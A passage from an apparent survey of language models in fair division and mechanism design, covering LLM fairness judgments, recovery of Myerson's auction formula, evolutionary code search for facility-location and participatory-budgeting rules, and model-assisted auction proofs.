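Giving the model a stake in the outcome also changed its answers, but in no consistent direction. In the problem with the division into 48, 60 and 52, Hosseini and Khanna told the model that it was one of the three people. As the third person, Gemini most often gave itself 97, compared with the 52 it usually gave that person as an outsider. As the second person, GPT-4o most often gave itself 20, compared with the 60 it gave that person as an outsider. Human answers did not differ significantly with or without a stake.

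Even changes that should be irrelevant had large effects. The researchers normally let a model answer freely and then asked it to convert its answer to JSON, a structured data format. When they asked for JSON straight away, the most common division changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. In this format, Gemini gave the same division in 99 of 100 attempts at one problem, but in only 7 after the researchers reordered the items. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that a template organised by item encourages a model to look for the best recipient of each item, which leads to the largest total value. Asking a model for code may have a similar effect, since code for an allocation rule often goes through the items one by one.

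### Judging a share instead of dividing

All four of those models are now old. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra, on a different task. Each model played one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure, and judged its own share. Each model answered the same questions, in the same order, as 150 people from an earlier experiment. Each person had answered ten questions, so each model gave 1,500 answers.

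They compared five standards of fairness, two of them strict. Envy-freeness requires that each person value their own share at least as much as each of the other three. Proportionality requires that each person's share be worth at least a quarter of the treasure to them. An envy-free division of the whole treasure is always proportional, because a share worth at least as much as each of the others must be worth at least the average, which is a quarter.

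The other three standards are looser because a strictly fair division may not exist when items cannot be divided. A pirate's share is envy-free up to one item if removing one item from any share that pirate envies would end the envy. It is proportional up to one item if adding one more item would bring it to a quarter of the treasure's value. The maximin share is the most a pirate could guarantee by sorting the treasure into four piles and taking the worst one.

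In one sample question, a pirate values the whole treasure at 241 and gets a jacket and a rum barrel worth 58, slightly less than a quarter of the total. The pirate values another pirate's share at 93. Adding a silver brick would bring the first pirate's share above a quarter, so that share is proportional up to one item.

The table shows how often people and models judged shares of each kind fair, in percent.

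| Who judged | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one item | Envy-free up to one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 81 | 66 | 46 | 48 | 39 |
| Phi-4 14B | 97 | 64 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 41 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 82 | 58 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 53 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
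| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Five of the seven models judged envy-free shares fair significantly more often than people did, and six judged the three looser standards fair significantly less often. Han and colleagues class three of the models as advanced reasoning models. Two of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, were the strictest about the looser standards, while the third, DeepSeek-R1, was about as strict as Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek 70B judged each standard fair about as often as people did. People and models ranked the standards in much the same order, but people accepted an approximate guarantee almost half the time, while GPT-5.6 Terra almost never did.

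The way the researchers measured fairness could explain part of this gap. In three of the five versions of the experiment, they asked whether the share was acceptable. In the other two, they offered a swap with another pirate and counted a refusal as a judgment that the share was fair. In those versions, a model that takes the most valuable share on offer would appear to have strict views about fairness. But when the pirate had reason to envy someone, the gap between models and people was especially wide for the direct question, so the swaps cannot explain all of it.

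The wording of the question affected everyone's answers. People who could see all the shares judged 73% of them fair when asked whether their own was acceptable, but only 31% when offered a swap. To find which standard the models applied, Han and colleagues had another model label the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek 70B and Phi-4. When these models saw only their own share, they mostly checked whether it came to a quarter of the total. When offered a swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. When asked whether a share was acceptable, with everyone's valuations in view, they mostly checked for envy. The labels are a model's judgments, although a second model largely agreed with them. Han and colleagues conclude that how designers pose a decision determines which fairness criterion a system applies, even if nobody states one.

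The seven models matched individual human answers between 55% and 67% of the time, and Phi-4, the smallest, matched them best, so a bigger model won't necessarily come closer to human opinion. Training on the human answers didn't solve the problem either. Phi-4 learned to answer "yes" to all the direct questions that showed every share, which raised its score because most people had said yes.

The human answers date from 2024 and come mostly from the United States and Canada, with 30 people per version of the experiment. Han and colleagues also note that their standards leave out need, merit and past disadvantage. A charity that asks for a fair allocation of calls or medicine is probably thinking of need first.

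### From dividing goods to writing a rule

Neither study of fair division asked a model to write an allocation rule, so both bear only indirectly on mechanism design. Some of the failures would probably disappear if the model wrote code instead. A model that cannot find the equal division among three people may still be able to write a line of code that measures the gap between the best-off and the worst-off, and leave the search for the smallest gap to a program. The model would still choose what to measure, and these experiments suggest that its choice could depend on which model is used, the wording of the prompt and the output format.

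Code also applies a mistaken definition more consistently than a model dividing goods directly. Giving everyone nothing was not among the human subjects' five most common answers to any of the ten problems. A program that minimises only the gap between people's shares could produce that result, because nobody would then have more than anyone else.

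## Drafting a rule from prior knowledge

In the fairness experiments, the models had to define "fair" themselves. Liu and colleagues gave their models a much narrower task, which was to write one formula that a program would score by revenue. They hoped to recover Myerson's virtual value, which economists have known since 1981. Their experiment therefore raises the question of how much of an answer a model works out and how much it recalls from training.

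### Looking for a known formula

The experiment, from February 2025, concerns the sale of one item to two bidders. Each bidder's value is drawn independently from the Beta(2,5) distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and makes low values more likely (the mean is 0.29). The model is prompted to write a Python function of at most five lines that takes one bidder's bid and returns a score. The bidder with the higher score gets the item, unless both scores are negative, in which case the seller keeps it. The function may use cdf(v) and pdf(v), which are the F(v) and f(v) of Myerson's formula. In each iteration, the model sees some earlier functions and writes a new one, and a program estimates the revenue the new function would bring.

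GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, started from a function that always returned zero and reached the virtual value after about 200 iterations. The table shows three formulas it tried along the way and its final formula, with their effects when values follow Beta(2,5).

| Score for a bid of v | Resulting auction |
|---|---|
| v | A plain second-price auction, which earns about 0.196 on average |
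| v + f(v) − F(v) | A bid of 0.2 beats a bid of 0.5 |
| v − F(v)/f(v) | A bid above about 0.34 never wins |
| v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) | The virtual value: a second-price auction with a reserve price of about 0.24, which earns about 0.222 |

The last two formulas look almost the same, but one of them excludes the bidders who would pay most. Nothing in the sequence of formulas GPT-3.5-Turbo proposed suggests that it was reasoning about auctions. It kept combining v, F(v) and f(v) in new ways, and the revenue estimates determined which combinations were kept.

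Those estimates were noisy, because each came from a few thousand simulated auctions. In some runs, the search found the virtual value and then left it for a formula that happened to score slightly higher:

v²f(v)/(1 − F(v)) − |v − 0.5| + v − 0.5.

With Beta(2,5) values, this amounts to a second-price auction with a reserve price of about 0.29, which actually earns about 0.216. Liu and colleagues tried scoring each formula on several distributions at once, but concluded that a formula can still overfit any fixed combination of the scores.

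When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Llama 3.1 70B, the virtual value appeared in the first or second iteration. When they asked these models for an explanation, the models cited Myerson's theory.

### How much the prompt had already settled

Much of Myerson's achievement was to show that comparing one score per bidder is enough, and the prompt reveals this. It also names the quantities that belong in the formula and tells the model not to use the distribution's parameters directly and to avoid arbitrary constants. Hand-written code computes the payments, and the model has to supply only one arithmetic expression in three quantities.

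In some runs, Liu and colleagues revealed even more of the formula, telling the model that it should begin with "v +" or "v −", or supplying 1 − F(v) as a ready-made function. These hints sometimes sped up the search. The researchers also tried standing instructions, such as to use a different arithmetic operator or switch two operands. These instructions helped too, but the researchers call them "to some extent too deliberate" because they already knew the answer when they wrote them.

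An easier variant shows how strongly the set-up shapes what a search finds. With a single bidder, only the sign of the score matters, so there is no need to divide by f(v), and the search found a version without the division sooner. (The paper prints that version as vf(v) − F(v) + 1. This is never negative, so the seller would give the item away for nothing. The correct expression is vf(v) + F(v) − 1, and the printed signs are presumably a slip.)

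### Recall

Liu and colleagues say that the stronger models seem to have connected the task with prior knowledge of Myerson's auction, and that this ability would help little with an unsolved problem.

A small change to the prompt supports their reading. When Liu and colleagues removed the opening sentence, "You are a mechanism design expert," GPT-4o no longer produced the virtual value at once and had to search, much as GPT-3.5-Turbo had. The sentence contains no information about auctions, so GPT-4o must have had the knowledge either way and used it only when the wording prompted it to. They mention this as an interesting finding but don't report the number of runs.

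This also makes the slow runs harder to interpret. GPT-3.5-Turbo may not have known the virtual value, or may have known it but failed to connect it with the task, and the researchers leave both possibilities open. Its 200 iterations do show that revenue estimates can guide a model to the right formula in a small space of formulas, even if the model doesn't recognise the problem.

Recall is useful in practice, since a seller who has never heard of Myerson would get the optimal auction from a single query. But a textbook problem cannot show whether a model can do more than recall. A more informative test would change the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, if the seller valued the item at 0.3, the right score would be the virtual value minus 0.3, and a model that recited the standard formula would sell too often.

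Models also recognise textbook mechanisms when they take part in them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), models in matching markets mentioned specific mechanisms and dominant strategies (those that are best whatever the others do) in their reasoning, although neither appeared in the prompts. They followed the designers' intentions more consistently than people do. They also misreported their preferences thoroughly when doing so got them a better match, as it can under the Boston mechanism, a well-known rule for assigning pupils to schools.

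### Newer models and problems without a textbook answer

Nobody seems to have published a test in which a 2026 model writes an auction rule from a single prompt. The closest comparison comes from operations research, the mathematics of running warehouses, queues and product ranges. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave four models one untuned prompt for each task and a Python sandbox with limited computing time. In the harder version, each model was given only a description of a class of problems and rough parameter ranges, and had to return an algorithm that ran unchanged on every test case.

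In all ten classes, the average result of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was better than that of the best published method for each case, or within 0.1% of it. On a type of production line where jobs return to the same machines, its algorithm cut costs by 5% compared with the best published result, which usually came from a neural network trained separately for each case. The oldest model in the test was less than eight months older than GPT-5.6 Sol and did much worse.

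Baek examined some of the winning algorithms and found familiar ideas with new tuning. For the production lines, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a variant of a scheduling rule from 2005. Baek cannot tell how much of the performance depends on the existing literature, or rule out that the test cases were in the training data, though she also tested the algorithms on new cases. When she asked for one algorithm to cover all the queueing networks, it performed substantially worse than separate algorithms for each type.

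These tasks differ from auction design in that the prompt states the objective and every relevant quantity mathematically, and nobody in the problem can gain by lying. A model that writes an auction rule has to find a good one among those under which bidders will tell the truth.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an attempt at a new problem that does involve strategic behaviour. Starting from a recent model of university grading in which grades can be manipulated, the author asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether a designer could use prices to deter manipulation instead of correcting for it afterwards. The author used three methods that differ in how they verify the mathematics. One adds a second language model as an adversarial checker.

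Each of the three methods led to a different mechanism. One works through student enrolment. Another charges or pays instructors through a Pigouvian transfer, which makes people bear the cost they impose on others. The third restricts what participants may report and uses no money, which is surprising because the question was about prices. The author warns that the most polished output was the least verified, and says that none of the methods proved a hard new theorem. Four models gave the same answer for the virtual value because there was a standard one to reproduce, whereas here one model gave three answers. Someone still has to decide which of them solves the intended problem.

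Proofs in auction theory, where researchers now disclose what their models contributed, offer better evidence of discovery. Early in 2026, these contributions could still stay close to a published text. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Song Zuo and David Woodruff report that Google's Gemini extended a version of the revelation principle from bids that are fractions to bids that are any real number. They gave Gemini the original paper and provided suggestions and minor corrections.

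Later contributions are harder to attribute to the models' memory. For *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol produced the first versions of several worst-case examples, which show that a guarantee for a familiar auction format cannot be improved beyond a certain point. For *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (2026), the human authors conceived two of the three main theorems and the key steps of their proofs, while GPT-6 Pro did much of the technical work on the third. For *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (2026), the authors used models mainly to tune numbers in proofs. The models also suggested analyses with slightly better bounds, but the authors omitted them because they found them obscure and saw no new insight in them.

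Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2026) had worked for some time on the problem in *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* before they gave a language model their notes, conjectures and partial proofs. To their surprise, it found a short proof that the best trading rule that respects people's incentives achieves at least half of the ideal gains from trade, an approximation factor of 2. Other researchers had recently shown that this factor is the best possible for one buyer and one seller. For some of the authors, this was the first time an AI system had solved a problem on which they had spent serious effort.

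These accounts come from the researchers themselves, and successes are more likely to be published than failures. Still, they make it hard to argue that models in this field can only repeat what they have read. But they concern proving statements about mechanisms rather than drafting rules, and people chose which statements were worth proving. A proof is also easier to judge than a draft rule, because an expert can check it line by line without asking whether it serves the right goal.

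### From a network operator's request to an auction

*Rethinking Strategic Mechanism Design In The Age Of Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Alabbasi and Alhussein, 2024) proposes that a model start from a request in words and choose what kind of rule to use. The proposal is for telecommunications, where operators have to share radio frequencies among many users. An operator might ask for an auction to allocate frequencies in a congested network and list objectives and constraints. The system would search a library of books, papers and code for relevant passages and add them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). The model would then return a description of the mechanism, its mathematical formulation and working code, along with prompts for other agents in the network if necessary.

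This design openly relies on recall. Lotfi and colleagues write that people will remain crucial for devising new mechanisms, which models can then apply.

In the semi-automated version, an expert has to validate every new mechanism, because a model can write a convincing proof that contradicts itself. Lotfi and colleagues argue that few people have the necessary expertise and that checking takes too long for a network that must reallocate frequencies in real time.

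The fully automated version removes the expert by no longer requiring a proof. The system could occasionally violate truthfulness and individual rationality as long as its overall payoff is high. The suggested model is earlier work by Lotfi, which combines the designer's payoff and the number of violations in a weighted sum. Suppose one rule earns 10 without violations and another earns 14 with three. If the penalty is 1 point per violation, the second rule wins by 11 to 10, but if it is 2 points, the second rule loses by 8 to 10. Somebody has to set this penalty, and a participant who finds one of the tolerated violations can exploit it every time.

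RegretNet also trades revenue against honesty, but its designers measured how much bidders could gain by lying. Lotfi and colleagues tested neither version of their pipeline, which they presented as a proposal for future research in a 2025 article in *IEEE Internet of Things Magazine*. Expert review would be hard to drop, because one of the article's suggested quality checks would wrongly mark an answer about auctions as incorrect for discussing an equilibrium, on the grounds that equilibria belong only to game theory. Vickrey's result that each of two bidders offers half her value in a first-price auction describes an equilibrium.

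### A designer that edits other agents' prompts

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, did run experiments, but with a much weaker kind of mechanism. Copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, play simple two-person games while another copy acts as designer. The designer can add a statement to one or both players' prompts and change how many rounds of messages they exchange, but it cannot change the payoffs.

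In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can stay on course or swerve. With illustrative payoffs, each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other 3. The researchers wanted the players to settle on one of the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves. The players discussed this sensibly but often failed to reach either outcome, even with several rounds of messages. Adding a designer without further training did not solve the problem. After the researchers trained the designer and the players for the task, the players reached one of these outcomes every time, and the designer's interventions were surprisingly small.

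A sentence can be enough in Chicken because the desired outcome is self-enforcing. If one player is prompted to "stay" and the other to "swerve", neither gains by disobeying, just as drivers gain nothing by ignoring a traffic light when the cross traffic is moving.

The Prisoner's Dilemma offers no such help, because each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Huh and Mohapatra gave one player the goal of reaching the equilibrium, in which both defect, and the other the goal of an efficient outcome. With training and a designer, the players settled on the outcome with the highest payoff for both, against the first player's stated goal. They did much the same without a designer when each knew the other's goal. The payoffs had not changed, so either player could still have gained by defecting. The result therefore depends on models going along with the text in their prompts,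 which a self-interested participant would have no reason to do.

The designer could also see each player's private information, which removes the problem that mechanism design exists to solve. Huh and Mohapatra call their approach "fairly bare-bone" and leave changes to payoffs and more complex rules to future work.

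## Evolutionary search over mechanism code

Other researchers have used the kind of search that led GPT-3.5-Turbo to Myerson's formula on problems without a textbook solution, such as where to put several bus stops or which projects a city should fund. The model cannot simply repeat a known answer to these problems, so the results are better evidence of what a search can achieve.

### From one generation of programs to the next

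The search begins with a prompt that describes the task and includes a function template that gives the function's name, inputs and output format. The model writes the body. Its output is partly random, so sending the same prompt 16 times usually yields 16 different programs, which form the initial population.

The fitness function then runs each program on a set of sample cases and scores it. The search discards programs that crash or take too long. It picks one or more parents from the rest, choosing programs with better scores more often, and copies their code into a new prompt. The prompt asks the model for a variant of one parent, or for a program that combines several parents or departs from them. The fitness function scores the offspring, the best programs of both generations survive, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

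Older genetic programming, such as Phelps's work on double auctions, produced variants by changing programs at random. A language model can use information about the problem to write variants, and most of them will at least run. Its weights stay fixed during the search, so only the surviving programs carry progress from one round to the next.

The method comes from work on mathematics and algorithms. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, evolves a single function inside a fixed program. It keeps separate populations, called islands, so that one early success does not displace all the other candidates.

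Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which Fei Liu (not the Liu who searched for Myerson's formula) and colleagues presented in the same year, adds a short description in words to each program. The model writes this description before the code, and separate prompts direct it to explore new ideas or modify an old one. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extends FunSearch to longer programs and a wider range of scientific and computing problems.

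In most of these applications, as in Baek's tasks, nobody can gain by lying. But the fitness function for a mechanism also has to account for how people might misreport.

### Bus stops on a street

Suppose a town wants to put bus stops on a street that runs from 0 to 1, and asks the residents where they live. Each resident wants the nearest stop to be as close to home as possible. If the town is building one stop, putting it at the median reported position minimises the total walking distance, and nobody can gain by lying. For example, if three residents live at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the stop goes at 0.4. The resident at 0.9 could move it only by claiming to live to the left of 0.4, which would move it further from her home.

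With two stops, a resident can sometimes shorten his walk by lying about where he lives, even if the planner picks the plan with the least total walking. Suppose three residents live at 0, 0.45 and 1, and the planner always puts a shared stop at the left-hand home of the pair. The first two residents then share a stop at 0 and the third gets her own, so the middle resident walks 0.45. If he claims to live at 0.55, the planner pairs him with the resident at 1 instead and puts their stop at 0.55, only 0.1 from his real home.

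Truthful rules for two stops exist, but their guarantees are poor. The best known guarantee for one without randomness is that the total distance for n residents will be at most n − 2 times the minimum. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for rules that do well on average. Its system, LLMMech, builds on EoH, which Liu helped design.

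### How LLMMech searches

Each candidate in LLMMech consists of a description, a Python function that turns residents' reported positions into facility locations, and a score. The score is the average distance to the nearest facility, plus a penalty of 1 if the measured regret exceeds a threshold, so lower is better. The planner can give some residents more weight in the average.

The model is GPT-4o mini, and the population has 16 members. A candidate of rank r in a population of N becomes a parent with probability proportional to 1/(r + N). With N = 16, the search picks the best candidate 8.7% of the time and the worst 4.6%, so weak candidates still have a fair chance of becoming parents. Survival is much more selective, because each generation adds 16 offspring and only the best 16 of the 32 programs remain.

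An exploration prompt shows the model two parents and asks for a rule with "a totally different form". A modification prompt shows it one parent and its score, and usually asks for different parameter settings. A run of 20 generations produces well over 300 programs and takes about half an hour on an ordinary computer.

An evolutionary search can get stuck when all the surviving rules are variations on one idea. To counter this, LLMMech can optionally evolve its prompts too. If the top three rules stay the same for three generations, the model receives the current exploration or modification prompts, each with the average score of the best rules it produced, and must write a new prompt unlike any of them. Up to five such prompts compete in a separate population. A new prompt is added only if at least one rule it produces runs within the time limit.

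The best truthful rule in the test with five residents and two facilities came from one of these new prompts, an instruction to mix clustering and optimisation techniques. The rule sorts the residents by position, splits them into the leftmost two and the rightmost three, and places a facility at the weighted median of each group.

### What LLMMech found

Thach and colleagues used 1,000 sets of positions for the search and 1,000 for testing, and tried ten misreports for each agent (resident) in each set. Each set had 5 or 10 agents, with 1 to 4 facilities to place. The positions came from four distributions: uniform, normal, Beta(1,9), which concentrates agents near 0, and Beta(9,1), which concentrates them near 1. In the main experiment, one of five agents or two of ten had a weight of 5, and the rest had a weight of 1.

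The table shows the average weighted distance for six of the settings with five agents, with any measured regret in brackets. "Best simple rule" is the best of three hand-designed types. MoulinNet is a neural network whose rules are strategyproof by construction. The last column gives the lowest possible distance if everyone were honest.

| Positions, facilities | Best simple rule | MoulinNet | LLMMech | LLMMech with prompt evolution | Honest optimum |
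|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2 | 0.06994 | 0.05382 | 0.06067 | 0.05241 | 0.04377 |
| Uniform, 3 | 0.03316 | 0.02555 | 0.03253 | 0.02085 (0.00173) | 0.01633 |
| Uniform, 4 | 0.01313 | 0.01239 | 0.01293 | 0.00856 (0.00030) | 0.00473 |
| Normal, 2 | 0.03360 | 0.03402 | 0.02303 (0.00404) | 0.02303 (0.00404) | 0.02303 |
| Beta(1,9), 2 | 0.01904 | 0.01575 | 0.01844 | 0.01603 | 0.01147 |
| Beta(9,1), 4 | 0.00305 | 0.00189 | 0.00304 | 0.00267 | 0.00108 |

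With one facility, the search always found a version of the weighted median, which is known to be optimal. With two or more, LLMMech with prompt evolution achieved a shorter weighted average distance to the nearest facility than MoulinNet in ten of the twelve five-agent settings. For example, with three stops on a one-kilometre street and uniformly distributed positions, its rule leaves people a weighted average of 21 metres from the nearest stop, compared with 26 metres for MoulinNet. MoulinNet was slightly better with two facilities under Beta(1,9) and clearly better with four under Beta(9,1).

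Some of the ten wins are less impressive than they look, because Thach and colleagues allowed a little regret, up to the amount a version of RegretNet had shown in training. Only three of the wins had no measured regret. In four others, including the one with normal positions in the table, the cost equals the honest optimum to the last digit. No rule can beat that optimum for any single set of positions, so an equal average means that the program finds the best locations for whatever people report, which is the kind of rule the man at 0.45 can exploit.

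The advantage does not depend entirely on tolerated lying, though. In a stricter test with the threshold set to zero and ten random sets of weights, LLMMech with prompt evolution still generally had a lower cost than the alternatives, including a RegretNet trained on 25 times as much data as before.

LLMMech's advantage over percentile rules seems to depend on having few agents or unequal weights. A percentile rule places each facility at a fixed rank among the reported positions, for example at the second and fourth of five residents, and is strategyproof. In the tests with 25 agents of equal weight, LLMMech with prompt evolution beat the best percentile rule in only 2 of 20 settings, tied in 9, and did slightly worse in 9.

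A program can accept a list of any length, which gives it a practical advantage over neural networks. Rules evolved for five agents ran unchanged on ten, whereas the networks had to be retrained from scratch, but the rules' results were uneven. For uniform positions and equal weights, a five-agent rule for four facilities had a cost of 0.034 with ten agents, lower than the best percentile rule's 0.041, but it had a regret of 0.004. With three facilities, the evolved rule's cost was 0.073, higher than the percentile rule's 0.059.

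The descriptions are less reliable than the code. One rule for ten agents and four facilities is described as using K-means clustering, which groups nearby points, and building at the centre of each group, but the program does no clustering. It lists each agent with weight 5 five times, sorts the resulting 18 entries, and builds at the 3rd, 8th, 13th and 18th. Thach and colleagues consider the repetition new and the rule strategyproof in general, since agents cannot lie about their weights.

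### Spending a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which public projects to fund from a fixed budget, and each project is funded in full or not at all. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) adapts the same kind of search to this problem in a system called LLMRule, again with GPT-4o mini. The model writes only a function that gives each project a priority. Fixed code then funds projects in that order, skipping any that cost more than the remaining budget.

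The score combines utility with fairness. Utility is the voters' total satisfaction as a share of the highest total the budget allows. A voter's satisfaction is either the number of funded projects they approved or the amount of money spent on those projects, and the researchers ran separate searches for the two measures.

Fairness concerns groups of voters who approve the same projects. For example, if a group makes up 30% of the voters and all its members approve a set of projects that costs at most 30% of the budget, each member should get at least as much satisfaction as that set would give them. Researchers call this requirement strong extended justified representation, and in some elections no outcome satisfies it. Thach, Sha and Chan therefore measure how close an outcome comes. For each set of projects that such a group supports, they divide the least satisfied member's satisfaction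 by the satisfaction the set would have given, capping the ratio at 1. The fairness measure is the average of these ratios.

Suppose 100 residents vote on €100,000, and 30 of them approve both a €30,000 playground and a €15,000 footpath. Their share of the budget would pay for either project but not both. If the city builds the footpath and nothing else they like, each of them gets half the value of the playground and the full value of the footpath. If the town has no other groups, the fairness measure is 0.75.

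Many researchers prefer a weaker requirement, under which only one member of each group has to get that much. Thach, Sha and Chan chose the stronger one partly because a program can check it faster. For each set of projects, the program only has to check the largest group that approves the set, a shortcut that fails for the weaker requirement. Before a language model was involved, people had therefore already adjusted the goal to what they could compute, as they did with ARMMAN's half-minute of listening. The search also checks at most 100 groups per election, starting with those whose share of the budget most exceeds the cost of their projects.

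The fitness score for each election is the utility, minus 1 if fairness is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, an outcome with utility 0.80 and fairness 0.96 scores 0.80, while one with utility 0.99 and fairness 0.94 scores −0.01. The researchers set the threshold at the highest average fairness that any hand-designed rule achieved on the training elections.

The final score is an average over all training elections, which weakens the penalty. By the published formula, a rule with a utility of 0.9 that misses the fairness threshold in half of the elections still scores 0.4. In the modification prompt, Thach, Sha and Chan ask the model to make a rule more proportional only if its score is negative. Otherwise they ask for different parameter settings, so a rule that scores 0.4 would never lead to a request for fairness. Their task description does not mention fairness either, and gives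 the highest average satisfaction as the only goal. The score also does not reward truthful voting.

### How LLMRule compares with existing rules

The data are 617 real elections from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, each with 3 to 25 projects. The search used 137 small elections (those with fewer than 1,000 voters), which leaves 480 elections for testing. The table shows results for approval voting, with satisfaction measured as money spent on approved projects.

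| Rule | Utility, small | Fairness, small | Utility, large | Fairness, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible utility | 1.000 | 0.643 | 1.000 | 0.536 |
| Greedy, most approvals first | 0.978 | 0.750 | 0.971 | 0.686 |
| Equal Shares, by money | 0.780 | 0.938 | 0.797 | 0.927 |
| Equal Shares, by number of projects | 0.732 | 0.955 | 0.722 | 0.959 |
| LLMRule | 0.802 | 0.940 | 0.814 | 0.901 |

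The Method of Equal Shares divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together. It often leaves much of the money unspent, so both versions in the table add a step that spends the rest. Without that step, the version by money reaches a utility of only 0.47 in large elections.

In small elections, LLMRule has slightly higher utility and fairness than the money-based version of Equal Shares. In large ones, its utility is 0.017 higher but its fairness is 0.026 lower, so the choice between them depends on how much a city values utility relative to fairness. The greedy rule, which Thach, Sha and Chan call the most widely used in practice, has much higher utility than either but is far less fair.

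When satisfaction is measured by the number of approved projects, there is little left to improve. In large elections, a greedy rule already reaches a utility of 0.984 and a fairness of 0.967, compared with 0.986 and 0.941 for LLMRule. In elections where voters distribute points, the greedy rule has a utility of 0.961 and a fairness of 1, compared with 0.972 and 0.993 for LLMRule.

One of the rules behind the results in the table ranks projects by

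√(approval rate) / (1 + cost/budget).

A project that 64% of voters approve and that would take 60% of the budget scores 0.8/1.6 = 0.50. One that 36% approve and that would take 10% scores 0.6/1.1 = 0.55, so it ranks higher. Squaring the formula keeps the same ranking and makes it easier to see that a project that costs the whole budget needs four times the approval of one that costs almost nothing to get the same score, a ratio that a city council could discuss.

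Another published rule, for elections with points, is harder to defend because its code does not match its description. According to the description, the rule penalizes expensive projects and guarantees a place for the N projects that voters value most. The code subtracts 1 − cost/budget from each project's score, which penalizes cheap projects more than expensive ones. N is the number of voters, which normally exceeds the number of projects, so the guarantee covers every project and only raises negative scores to zero. The rules found for this type of election still did well on average. A fitness function tests only outcomes, so useless code can survive if it does little harm.

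The training data affected the balance between the two goals. When Thach, Sha and Chan ran the search on synthetic elections, the resulting rules' utility on small real elections rose from 0.802 to 0.884, but their fairness fell from 0.940 to 0.863. A likely reason is the threshold, which hand-designed rules determine. Those rules reach a fairness of at most about 0.78 on synthetic elections, compared with 0.96 on small real ones, so the search had to meet a lower threshold even though the formula was the same.

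### Searching or just sampling

A run of LLMMech generates more than 300 programs with GPT-4o mini. A simpler baseline would generate 300 programs independently and keep the best. If that worked as well, the parents, offspring and evolving prompts would add nothing. Neither the LLMMech paper nor the LLMRule paper reports this comparison.

The same doubt applies to the apparent benefit of prompt evolution. With five agents and three facilities, the cost was 0.02085 with prompt evolution and 0.03253 without it. But Thach and colleagues report the best rule from nine runs per setting with prompt evolution and from only three without it, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

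*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, September 2026) reports a comparison with equal budgets in mobile networks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote programs that divide a transmitter's capacity between four services with guaranteed speeds and all other traffic. Each service's signal fades and recovers on its own schedule, and even with perfect reception, capacity is too low to meet all four guarantees. The program receives signal information one step late and must choose which services to give up on temporarily.

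Each method had ten runs, and each run generated 64 programs. In the sampling runs, the model wrote all 64 independently from the same prompt. In the evolution runs, it wrote 16 and then made four variants in each of twelve rounds. Each variant had one of the current top four programs as its parent, and the prompt included the parent's score and diagnostics, such as how often each service missed its target. Every run returned its best-scoring program, which the researchers then tested on 200 simulated signal patterns that the search had not used.

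| Method | Average score on new signal patterns |
|---|---|
| Sampling, keep the best | 0.158 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 |
| Evolution from a weak fixed-threshold rule | 0.529 |
| Evolution from a 40-line greedy program | 0.608 |
| Evolution from an expert's rule | 0.677 |
| The expert's rule itself | 0.613 |
| Reference rule that sees the current signal | 1.052 |

Evolution scored about twice as high as sampling. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.16, so the gap is only about twice its standard error. Sampling gained little after the first few programs, while evolution was still improving when the budget ran out, so a larger budget might have widened the gap.

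The services do not report preferences, so nobody in this problem can gain by lying. In mechanism design, a small change to a good rule can make it manipulable, which incurs the full penalty, so improving a parent step by step may be harder. The benefit probably also depends on the model, since models that recalled Myerson's formula immediately left nothing for the search to improve.

Human input to the search mattered at least as much as the search itself. The fixed-threshold rule scores slightly below zero on its own, but evolution reached 0.529 when it started from that rule, compared with 0.327 when it did not. This gain is larger than evolution's gain over sampling. The rule contains the formula linking signal quality to speed, which the prompt does not give. Code length may matter too. On the patterns used in the search, a 134-line program improved only from 0.297 to 0.394, while the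 40-line greedy program improved from 0.204 to 0.564, though the two also differed in structure and in the knowledge they contained.

The search also left simple mistakes in place. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari read five evolved programs that had scored below the expert's rule and found a numerical error in each. One program used a coefficient of 11.8, which made its estimate of the speed from a good signal five times what the network could deliver. Changing the coefficient to 2.19 raised the program's score on the search patterns from 0.32 to 0.73, above the average result of any of their evolutionary searches.

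## Enforcing truthful reporting during the search

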